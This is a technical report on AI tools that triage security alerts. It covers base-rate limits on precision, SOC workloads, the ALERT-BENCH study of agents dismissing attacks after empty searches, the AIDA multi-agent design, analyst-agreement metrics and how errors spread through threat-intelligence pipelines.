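# Human review and documentation of AI tools that triage security alerts

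## Security alerts, triage and the place of people in it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, together with its tools, that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work starts with alerts, which are messages from detection tools that some recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most suspicious patterns have innocent explanations, so someone has to decide quickly whether to dismiss each alert as harmless or escalate it to a person for deeper investigation. Practitioners call this first decision triage, and also use the word for the first sorting of reports about software vulnerabilities.

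AI tools now make or influence many of these decisions. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Of these practitioners, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The other users work with the tools individually, often with no agreed way to check the output. Some tools only recommend a verdict, while others close alerts themselves or carry out a mitigation, which is an action to stop or limit an attack, such as isolating a machine or blocking an address.

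### The path of an alert

Computers and network monitors record events such as logins, connections and downloads in logs. A detection rule is a condition that software checks against those logs, and a match produces an alert. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs one intrusion in enough detail to follow the whole path. The intrusion was at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois.

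At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server there with a username that had no password. No rule matched the break-in itself. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to scan other machines, trying connections to find a way in. The scanning matched a rule because the server had contacted 250 different outside machines on the same port within five seconds. The first alert went out at 03:44.

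People who write detection rules have to choose how specific to make them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in SOCs, found that rules matching a general trait of malicious behaviour cause significantly more work for analysts. Practitioners still write these rules because they expect them to catch more attacks.

An alert contains little more than a time, the addresses involved and a category. It goes into the SIEM (security information and event management), the searchable store where a SOC collects its logs and alerts. NCSA's SIEM also takes in system logs, audit records and threat intelligence (collected and assessed information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave). An analyst can search the SIEM to see what else the machine has been doing, then decide what to do. In the database case, an analyst recognised the intrusion at 07:11 and cut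 the server off. By then the intrusion had set off 1,101 alerts. The network monitor raised 17,839 alerts in total that day.

Many SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which Tier 1 does the initial triage, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats. Tier 1 analysts are typically the most junior, so the people with the least experience decide which alerts reach the other tiers.

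The two possible errors in that decision have unequal consequences. If a Tier 1 analyst escalates a harmless alert, a colleague wastes some time and then closes it. If the analyst dismisses a real one, it leaves the queue, and the higher tiers, who see what Tier 1 escalates, have no reason to open it. Some of the evidence is also lost. NCSA deletes its connection logs after two years because of their size, and its monitor saves space by merging many scans into one alert that omits the list of machines scanned. A wrongly dismissed attack comes to light only through something else, such as a later alert, a user's complaint or a search of old logs.

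On five days about a month before the break-in, the database attacker had used the same address to scan at least 175 of the centre's machines, including the one they later took over. Each scan raised an alert, but none drew attention. Ignoring the alerts was probably reasonable, given that the centre's automatic defences blocked attempts from 721,169 outside addresses over 578 days.

### Errors and the base rate

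A false positive is a harmless alert that the tool or analyst escalates, and a false negative is a real attack that they dismiss. Three measures follow from these:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that get escalated.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that get escalated.
- Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks.

The last two are easy to confuse, and the confusion matters, because a tool can have a very low false-positive rate and very low precision at once. Take a tool that receives 100,000 alerts, of which 0.01%, or 10, come from real attacks. Its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate 1%. On average it will sort them like this:

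| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009.4 | 98,990.6 | 100,000 |

The tool escalates about 1,000 false alarms along with 9 or 10 real attacks, so its precision is 9.5 divided by 1,009.4, or 0.94%. Better recall would hardly help, since a tool that caught all ten attacks would still reach only 0.99%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more, and cutting it to 0.1% raises precision to about 9%. For half of the escalated alerts to be real, the tool could wrongly escalate only about one in 10,500 harmless alerts.

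The tool in this example is still useful. It cuts the number of alerts people must review by 99%, and an escalated alert is 94 times as likely to be real as one picked at random. But a supervisor who spot-checked dismissed alerts at random would rarely find a mistake, because only about one in 200,000 was wrongly dismissed.

The argument is an old one in this field. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy vastly outnumber the sick. People's habit of leaving that rarity out of their estimate is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then applies Bayes' theorem to intrusion alarms. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

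P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

The left-hand side is precision. Axelsson imagines a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so P(I) is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that never misses then needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to around 2%. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, but he relied on studies of plant control because nobody had yet run the experiment on security staff. Later laboratory work gives his view some support. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 experiment in which participants trained on alarms that were 12% real went on to miss more attacks and raise more false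 alarms than those trained on alarms that were 52% real.

Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% figure as a sign that Axelsson's constraint still binds, and they note that it rests on a single SOC. That SOC is NCSA, where Yang and colleagues examined 14,429,534 network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 and tied 1,114 of them to true attacks, or 0.008%, which rounds to 0.01%. The figure is less certain than it looks. The database intrusion described above produced 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts. Without it, 13 alerts remain, from two attacks, or roughly one in 1.1 million. The true share could also be higher, because the researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts, and some of those may belong to attacks that everyone missed.

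The figure also depends on what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues use "true attack" only for attacks that succeeded. Another 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts, and 49% from what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. One example is an alert about a weak encryption key on a machine that is about to be retired. If failed attempts counted as real attacks, the tool in the worked example would have a precision of about 97%. But failed attempts are a poor target for triage, because about 97% of them were scans, and the centre's defences had already blocked them without anyone's help.

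Even with this uncertainty, most of the tool's alarms would be false. With 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, true alarms outnumber false ones only if more than about 1 alert in 100 is a real attack, which is about a hundred times the NCSA figure. Other SOCs may differ, because NCSA runs an unusually open research network and the data exclude alerts from individual machines.

False negatives also arise before triage begins. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with alert records, 4 raised no relevant network alert, so reviewing the alerts more carefully would not have found them. Account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other parties or tools noticed the other two.

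### More alerts than people can read

A tool that is right 99% of the time on harmless alerts can still produce mostly false alarms, but having people read every alert instead would take far more staff than a typical security operations centre (SOC) has. *SANS Institute's AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) uses the example of an organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) reports that the typical SOC has ten staff and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. With ten people working ordinary weeks, a SOC that never closes has only two or three on shift at any time, and some of those will be engineers or managers.

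How many alerts go unread as a result is harder to establish than the marketing suggests. The *AI-Human Collaboration* paper, which the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, puts it at nearly half, adds that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and credits the SANS survey of 2025. Crowley's published report of that survey contains neither number, and the 2026 edition gives no share of uninvestigated alerts either. The other recent estimates come from companies that sell AI for this work:

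- *TechSpective's Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a study that the vendor Crogl sponsored. The average organisation in it had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, who investigated 37%.
- Kohgadai (2025), in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*, gives results from nearly 300 respondents to a survey by the vendor Prophet Security: 960 alerts a day on average, with 40% never investigated.
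- *Expert Insights' Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) covers Prophet's next survey, of 250 people, where the uninvestigated share was 28%. In that survey 60% said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a material incident.

The uninvestigated share therefore ranges from 28% to 63%, though "investigated" may not mean the same thing in each survey. In the Crogl figures, the 37% of 4,330 daily alerts that were investigated comes to about 1,600 a day, or some 230 for each of the seven staff. That leaves roughly two minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift, enough for little more than a quick look.

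Still, the backlog is real, and the best evidence for it comes from NCSA, which has nothing to sell. After automatic blocking, about 13,764 network alerts a day remained for its team of nine. Delay also does damage. In the NCSA incident reports that record the hour, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. In the database case, 3 hours and 27 minutes passed between the first alert and the first human action. Intruders take an average of 48 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to others, according to the security company CrowdStrike, whose figure the SANS Institute paper repeats.

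A SOC that refuses to automate also misses attacks, because an alert that nobody opens helps the attacker as much as one that somebody wrongly dismisses.

### How much a person decides

People mostly contribute context to triage. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2025) lists things that analysts weigh and mainstream tools often cannot connect to an alert: which assets the business depends on, who its users are, what the law requires of it, and even the political situation in its country. Much of this is known to people but not written down. In the NCSA data, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system and never documented.

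An organisation can combine this knowledge with a tool's speed in three ways. The handling of a single alert, such as one about a weak encryption key on an old server, would differ in each.

With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. If the tool recommends dismissing an alert, it gives its reason, and the alert stays open until an analyst agrees.

With a human on the loop, the tool acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. It closes the alert at once, and the closure appears on a list for the analyst on shift, who can reopen the alert.

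Under full automation, the tool closes each alert without anyone reviewing the decision. NCSA's blocking system works this way on the alerts it covers, and it acts only on patterns that the SOC considers high-confidence. In the second period of the study, it handled 6,474,204 alerts, 44.9% of the total, without an analyst. Even so, about 2.5 million of those alerts, or 39%, were benign triggers, set off by legitimate activity such as scans by security firms.

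These arrangements apply to particular actions, so one tool can work under all three. A SOC might let a language-model agent dismiss routine alerts unsupervised but require approval before it isolates a server. The distinctions also blur as the volume of alerts grows. A person overseeing a tool as it worked through NCSA's 13,764 daily alerts would see a new verdict about every six seconds, day and night, and would be on the loop in name only. Since people cannot check everything, a SOC has to choose which verdicts they review and what information they are shown with each one.

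Two proposed safeguards address that choice. The first is for each tool to document its method, its known biases (systematic tendencies to err in one direction, or on one kind of system, user or attack) and the data it lacked. The second is for people to review the tool's verdicts, especially any mitigation that could break a bespoke system (one that is custom-built, old or specially configured, and whose behaviour standard tools do not account for). Human review depends on the documentation, because a reviewer who sees only a verdict cannot tell, for example, that the tool never had the server's logs.

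## How an AI tool reaches a verdict on an alert, and how it errs

AI triage tools follow two broad designs, which differ in what evidence the tool has when it reaches a verdict. A fixed classifier computes a score from a set list of facts about each alert. A language-model agent chooses what to search for, reads the results and then decides.

### Classifiers and agents

Engineers building a fixed classifier first choose which facts, called features, it will use. Ndichu and colleagues list the usual ones: the alert's type and severity, how often similar alerts arrive, how important the machine is, whether threat intelligence mentions the address, and how analysts closed such alerts before. The engineers then train a model on past alerts and analysts' decisions about them. The model is often a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts alerts by a series of questions about the features.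 Together, the trees produce a score, and the tool dismisses every alert that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, and production teams typically want to miss fewer than 2% of attacks.

A classifier is fast and always gives the same score to the same features, but it cannot look anything up. If a technician announces a network scan by email, the email won't affect the score unless the classifier has a feature for announcements. Classifiers also learn the peculiarities of the organisation that supplied the training data. Ndichu and colleagues give the example of a machine whose alerts are always harmless in the training data because it runs the organisation's own scans. If an attacker took over that machine, the classifier would probably score its alerts as harmless.

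A language-model agent starts with the text of the alert. The model generates a search request, such as for all of a user's logins in the past hour. Ordinary software runs the search on the SIEM and returns the matching records as text. The model then generates either another request or a verdict with reasons. An agent can therefore follow a lead that nobody anticipated, but its evidence is limited to what its searches return.

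Some organisations combine the two approaches. In the SOC of Elastic, a company that sells SIEM software, fixed queries close the obvious false positives and agents investigate the rest. A language model can also work much like a classifier, labelling each alert in one pass without searching. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained models of this kind and compared them with a decision-tree classifier. The language models gave 94.2% of alerts the correct risk level, against 82.1% for the classifier. On a public dataset not used in training, the language models' accuracy fell to 72.1%, and further training on 500 examples from that dataset raised it to 81.7%. The paper does not report the classifier's score on the new data, so it is unclear whether language models are any more accurate on an unfamiliar network.

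### One investigation, step by step

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an October 2026 preprint by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, includes a condensed record of an agent handling an alert about a successful login to a mail server. The user was rebecca.blake, the login came from an address inside the organisation's network, and the SIEM rated the alert's severity 3 out of 15.

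The model received the alert, its instructions and a description of the searches it could request. It could look up alerts by rule, machine and time, find records that mention a user or address, count alerts, or look for unusual patterns. Its searches returned the account's recent history, which contained seven successful logins from the same address within three minutes.

The model then interpreted the records and proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95. Its stated reasoning was that seven logins in three minutes were too close together for a person and looked like a script, that attackers often use valid accounts, and that the records contained no innocent explanation. Whether these were the real reasons is a separate problem.

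The proposal was wrong because the alert was harmless. The logins were consistent with a mail program that kept reconnecting, and the records showed no failed login, outside address or other sign of an attack. The search had worked, but the model treated the lack of an innocent explanation as evidence of an attack. When the same researchers tested agents on a larger scale, the agents made the opposite mistake far more often, taking a lack of incriminating records as evidence that an alert was harmless.

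### The ALERT-BENCH test

Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to measure how well agents triage alerts when they have to find the evidence themselves. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a live SIEM, so that an agent's searches returned the records an analyst would have seen. The logs come from a public dataset and include a staged attack. The researchers used the attack's known timeline to label each alert as attack-related or harmless, and hid the labels from the agents. The test sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 are attack-related.

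The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025) and the same searches. Some of the counts below were calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Approach | Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 (40%) | 1 |
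| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen in light of the last result | 116 (52%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then criticism and revision of the verdict | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that the model answers itself | 158 (70%) | 69 |

Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the simplest one did best. Extra computation did not help. Chain-of-Verification missed the most attacks, although it processed 33,438 tokens (the short pieces of text that models work with) per alert, compared with 5,075 for Direct-Prompt.

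Of the 225 attacks, 199 were caught by at least one of the five approaches, so most were detectable with the searches available. The failures therefore had a lot to do with how each agent investigated.

### Why the agents missed attacks

The researchers reviewed the recorded steps of all 6,235 investigations. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The other approaches had similar gaps. Of the 602 missed attacks, 211 came from investigations that had found no records.

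A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the agent picked too short a period, the wrong machine or a term that appears only once. None of the five approaches checked whether the agent had searched widely enough. Searching for longer did not solve this. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty searches.

The agents treated empty searches as grounds for dismissing an alert, although an empty search was almost no evidence that the alert was harmless. In investigations that found nothing, they dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attacks, so 82% of these dismissals were correct. Dismissing alerts at random would have been correct equally often, because 82% of the whole sample was harmless. The agents may have missed some of the attacks for another reason, since an attack that leaves few traces is hard to find by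 any method.

Self-review made the model's verdicts less accurate. With Self-Refine, the model changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations and raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification cut the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine reversals, the model had retrieved no new records. It reached a different verdict from the same evidence, with its earlier reasoning still available.

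The agents also put no more work into dismissals than into escalations. A dismissal ought to require a more thorough search, because wrongly dismissing an alert does more harm than wrongly escalating one. The average number of searches before each decision differed by at most 25%, and four of the five approaches found fewer records before dismissing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. This overlaps with the problem of empty searches, since an agent that dismisses alerts when it finds nothing will have found less before its dismissals.

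### AIDA, the proposed remedy

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It splits the work among four components, which share a ledger of evidence and decisions. They can add to the ledger but not change earlier entries.

The Strategist is a language model that chooses the searches, up to five per round, and then proposes a verdict with the supporting records. It proposed escalating the mail login.

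The Executor is ordinary software with no language model. It runs each search and notes whether the search found records, ran properly but found nothing, or failed. An empty result counts as an unresolved gap unless it supports an innocent explanation.

The Adversary is another language model that checks the proposed verdict against the evidence. It does not receive the Strategist's private reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same misreading. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that specific evidence is missing. In the mail case, it objected that the ledger contained only successful logins from one internal address.

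The Judge, also a language model, compares the verdict and the objection with the evidence, then either rules on the alert or orders another round of searching, up to three rounds in all. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was complete enough to justify closing the alert. It accepted the Adversary's objection and dismissed the mail alert.

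On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 attacks and escalated 12 harmless alerts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.958, against 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. As its designers intended, AIDA searched more before dismissing an alert (4.79 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.27). Each alert took AIDA 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, compared with under $0.02 for the cheapest of the five approaches.

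The researchers also ran an ablation test, removing parts of AIDA to see what each contributed. They used 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Version | Attack alerts caught (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist decides alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| No Judge: the Adversary decides | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
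| No Adversary: the Judge decides | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge was the only change that made a statistically clear difference to F1. The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the Adversary and Judge reduced false alarms from five to one.

Across the full sample, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's 1,247 proposed verdicts. As in the mail case, all 31 were false alarms. The Judge never changed a dismissal to an escalation and never ordered a second round, so AIDA's improvement in catching attacks came entirely from the first stage, before any independent challenge.

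The Strategist's written instructions may explain much of that. They tell the model that a search that finds nothing is not evidence that an alert is harmless, and that for a scan, the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. The researchers adjusted the system's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They report no test that gave any of the five earlier approaches the same instructions, so it is hard to separate the effect of AIDA's structure from the effect of its instructions.

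### How far the results carry

None of the arithmetic in this part is in the paper. It is the present author's, worked from the published counts.

The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH are easy to tell from the harmless ones if one knows which detection rules to look for. Two rules, both about web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.989, which is higher than AIDA's. The comparison relies on hindsight, because nobody could have known before the attack that these two rules would matter. On a real network, broken links and mistyped addresses would also set off such rules, but the sample contains no such harmless errors, so it doesn't test whether an agent can distinguish them from an attack.

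Because the alerts were easy, AIDA's good results are weak evidence that it would do well in a SOC. The five common approaches missed many attacks even among these alerts, which is stronger evidence that they would do badly in a SOC. That result applies to one model from early 2025, though, and newer models may investigate better.

The attacks also varied little. All but five of the attack alerts came from an attacker listing a web server's directories or scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses. The other five came from scans for running services and from the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, and AIDA missed four of them. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, as the researchers note. Most of the score reflects how well AIDA detects scanning, but triage matters more at the later stages of an attack.

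Real attacks make up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, compared with 0.01% at NCSA. On ALERT-BENCH, AIDA escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.17%, and its precision was 94.8%. At NCSA's share of attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.82%, so about one escalated alert in 122 would be real. With only 12 false alarms, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.7% and 2%, which would put precision at NCSA's share between about 0.5% and 1.4%.

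Direct-Prompt wrongly escalated only one harmless alert, so its precision at this base rate would be nearly 6%, about seven times AIDA's. A rate based on one false alarm is very uncertain, but there is clearly a trade-off between catching real threats and avoiding false alarms. Out of 100,000 alerts, 10 of them real, AIDA would catch nearly all 10 and raise about 1,170 false alarms, while Direct-Prompt would catch 6 and raise about 100.

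A SOC might well accept AIDA's trade-off. At NCSA, 13,764 network alerts a day remained after automatic blocking. If AIDA's error rates carried over to that network, it would produce around 160 false escalations from each day's alerts, or 18 for each member of the nine-person team, at a cost of about $1,500.

A second test gives a little evidence on that assumption. The researchers ran AIDA, but not the five other approaches, on another staged attack from the same dataset family, with 337 alerts, of which 20 (5.9%) were attack-related. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated 2 of the 317 harmless ones. At the NCSA base rate, those rates would give a precision of about 1.5%. AIDA missed the remaining attack alert because the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and Judge both accepted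 the dismissal, and an independent check of the evidence cannot easily detect that some is missing.

The results also depend heavily on the underlying model. With the same design and instructions, Llama 3.1 8B caught 5 of the 54 attacks in the 300-alert set. Gemma4 31B caught all 54, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that an organisation could run on its own machines, matched GPT-4.1's scores.

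### Agreement with analysts

In a staged attack, researchers know which alerts were real. They don't know this for alerts from working SOCs, so tests on those alerts usually treat the analysts' decisions as correct.

In *CORTEX* (2025), Wei, Tay and colleagues did this with several thousand investigations from production SOCs. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security. In CORTEX, one agent assigns an alert to one or more of seven procedures, such as the ones for unusual logins or new user accounts. Other agents gather evidence and apply set criteria, such as whether someone logged in from two places more than 500 miles apart in an impossibly short time. A final agent escalates the alert if any procedure gives grounds for it.

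CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, while the median time per alert rose from 45 seconds to about two and a half minutes. It is unclear what the false-positive rate measures, because Wei and colleagues describe it as computed on the alerts that the tool judged not to need action. If it is an ordinary false-positive rate, 14.2% is twelve times AIDA's. They also define recall without reporting it, so the share of real incidents that CORTEX dismissed is unknown. They label alerts with insufficient evidence "Undetermined" and count them among the alerts that need no action. A tool that learned from these labels or scored well on them would make the same mistake as the agents in ALERT-BENCH, which closed alerts because they had found too little evidence.

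The analysts' own decisions contain errors too. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to security incidents, estimates that Tier 2 analysts detect roughly 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. A tool that always agreed with such analysts would miss 10–15% of attacks but score 100% for agreement, and catching an attack they had missed would lower its score.

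Elastic has published agreement figures for two of its systems. The first handles software vulnerability reports that outside researchers submit for a reward through the platform HackerOne. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the two previous years combined, and attributes the increase to researchers' use of AI. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a language model works through each report in eight stages, and a separate review challenges its conclusions. When a practical test is worthwhile, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary, isolated machine. Processing a typical report costs about $2, whereas a senior engineer would need 30 to 60 minutes.

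The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. Elastic had adjusted the system's rules against its full history of 3,317 reports, so the 764 may not have been an independent test. In a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustment raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Engineers had still rejected about a third of the reports the system would have accepted. Engineers spend most of their triage time on reports they end up closing, so a tool that rejected every report might also agree with them fairly often.

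Agreement can also hide errors that people and the tool share. Elastic found that the most frequent cause of wrong triage, for both people and AI, was adopting the report's own description of how serious the flaw was. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of the system did this without checking. If an alarming report leads both an engineer and the tool to overrate a flaw, their agreement counts as a success. Elastic's engineers still make the final decision on every report, and the company has not yet published accuracy figures for new reports, which it acknowledges are the figures that matter.

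The second system triages alerts in Elastic's own SOC. Elastic says that the share of verdicts matching the analysts' reasons for closing cases rose from 60% to 92% without a change of model. The improvement came from giving the agents instructions for each detection rule, details about the user, and the analysts' decisions on the same rule over the past 30 days.

The agents' verdicts and the analysts' verdicts influence each other. The agents' instructions tell them to treat the analysts' past decisions as the truth, so if the analysts wrongly dismissed a certain kind of alert last week, the agents may dismiss it again this week. The analysts see the agents' verdict before choosing their own, and can accept it and close the case with one click. Each click counts as a correct verdict, whether or not the analyst checked the evidence. Some of the rise in agreement is surely real, since analysts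 had ignored the earlier, less accurate summaries, but the agreement rate cannot show how much.

A tool can give the correct verdict on most alerts and still miss many attacks. On ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt gave the correct verdict on 92.6% of alerts (calculated for this report) but missed two-fifths of the attacks.

### Evidence from working SOCs

In their May 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of AI alert screening by where their evidence came from, using three tiers that are unrelated to analyst tiers. Tier 1 studies used real SOC alerts or a tool in operation. Tier 2 studies used public benchmarks or simulations with defined attacks. Tier 3 studies had limited or synthetic data, or no measurements.

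| Purpose of the tool | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out false alarms | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Triage and prioritisation | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Linking related alerts | 0 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Language-model assistance | 2 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 9 | 65 | 13 | 87 |

Only 9 of the 87 studies reached Tier 1. One of the nine is the NCSA study, which measured alerts without testing a tool, and the survey's authors took part in four others. ALERT-BENCH came out too late for the survey but would belong in Tier 2. Only one of the 87 evaluated a tool in more than one environment, so there is hardly any evidence on whether a tool that works in one SOC will work in another. Ndichu and colleagues advise treating the published performance figures as upper bounds.

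The most impressive Tier 1 figures come from a fixed classifier. Ban, one of the survey's authors, and his colleagues reported in 2021 that their classifier caught 99.6% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the 1 in 100,000 needed in Axelsson's example. The result covers one class of highly critical alerts in a single organisation, and other researchers cannot repeat it because the classifier's features are not public.

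For language models, the Tier 1 evidence comes from two studies that have not been peer reviewed. Microsoft ran a trial of its own product, Security Copilot, with 149 novice analysts. Those who used it were 26% faster and 7% more accurate, but the trial was not blinded. The other study followed 45 analysts in one SOC for ten months and classified the 3,090 questions they asked GPT-4. The analysts mostly used it to understand commands and to write or edit text, and the study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right. Neither study measured how often an agent working alone dismisses a real attack.

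## How errors enter automated threat intelligence

Alert classifiers often factor in whether the address in an alert appears in threat intelligence. A mistake in that intelligence can affect the verdict before the tool examines anything on the organisation's own network. The original report may be wrong, software may misread it, or someone may have planted it.

*Towards an AI-Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence Processing Pipeline* (Alevizos and Dekker, 2024) describes a system that covers the whole path from a published report to a blocked address, which makes it a convenient example. The paper, published as an opinion piece in the journal *Electronics*, proposes a design but reports no experiment, so its statements about how well the system would work are predictions.

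### The four stages

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Threat feeds, vendor reports, social media, dark-web monitoring, the organisation's own data | Items that passed a credibility check, sorted by attacker, technique and so on |
| Collaborative analysis | The sorted items, plus analysts' knowledge and corrections | Ranked threats and a joint assessment |
| Automated mitigation | The assessment, plus a database of the organisation's machines and software | Recommended changes, and some that the system makes itself |
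| Resilience verification | The intelligence and the defences now in place | Results of simulated attacks and a single score |

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators, traces such as addresses or file names that point to an attacker. When the software ingests a feed, it discards indicators that seem irrelevant and compares the rest across sources. If two independent sources report the same threat, the software gives it a higher credibility score.

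In the second stage, machine-learning models look for patterns and rank the threats. Analysts add context and mark false positives, and the models learn from those corrections.

The third stage uses playbooks, which are scripted responses to known threats. If the system recognises the malware Emotet, for example, it isolates the affected machines, blocks the associated addresses and notifies the response team. It can also change firewall rules as traffic changes.

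In the last stage, the system simulates attacks suggested by the incoming intelligence, monitors the network and calculates a "cyber resilience index". Alevizos and Dekker compare the index to the S&P 500 but give no formula for it.

### One mistake, counted three times

A single error could pass through all four stages, as in this invented example. A security company runs malware in isolation and publishes a report listing every address the malware contacts. The malware first checks that it is online by contacting an ordinary website, so the list includes a harmless server at a hosting company. One threat feed copies the list, a second imports the first feed, and a third picks up a news article about the report. The server also runs the ordering system of one of the organisation's suppliers.

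At ingestion, the pipeline finds the address in three feeds, with three formats and three dates, and counts three sources. Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 addresses is malicious, and that a feed is 50 times as likely to list a malicious address as a harmless one. One listing raises the probability that the address is malicious from 0.1% to 4.8%. Three independent listings raise it to 99.2%, because each multiplies the odds by 50. The pipeline would therefore put the probability at 99.2%, but these listings are copies, which add no evidence. The correct figure is still 4.8%, so a block would be wrong about 95 times in 100.

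The second-stage analyst sees a high score and three sources. The organisation's own logs seem to confirm the threat, because its machines contact the address every day to place orders.

In the third stage, the system blocks the address and the orders stop. Alevizos and Dekker suggest that the system should watch for further attempts from a blocked address and refine its profile of the threat. The supplier's server keeps trying to send confirmations, and each attempt looks like the work of a persistent attacker.

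The fourth stage simulates an attack from the address. The block stops it, so the score may well go up, although the test has not checked whether the block was justified.

Alevizos and Dekker specify that sources should be independent and propose mapping the relationships between them, which could reveal copying. They don't explain how the software would establish independence or what it should do with copies. One remedy would be to trace each entry to its original observation, then count observations instead of feeds.

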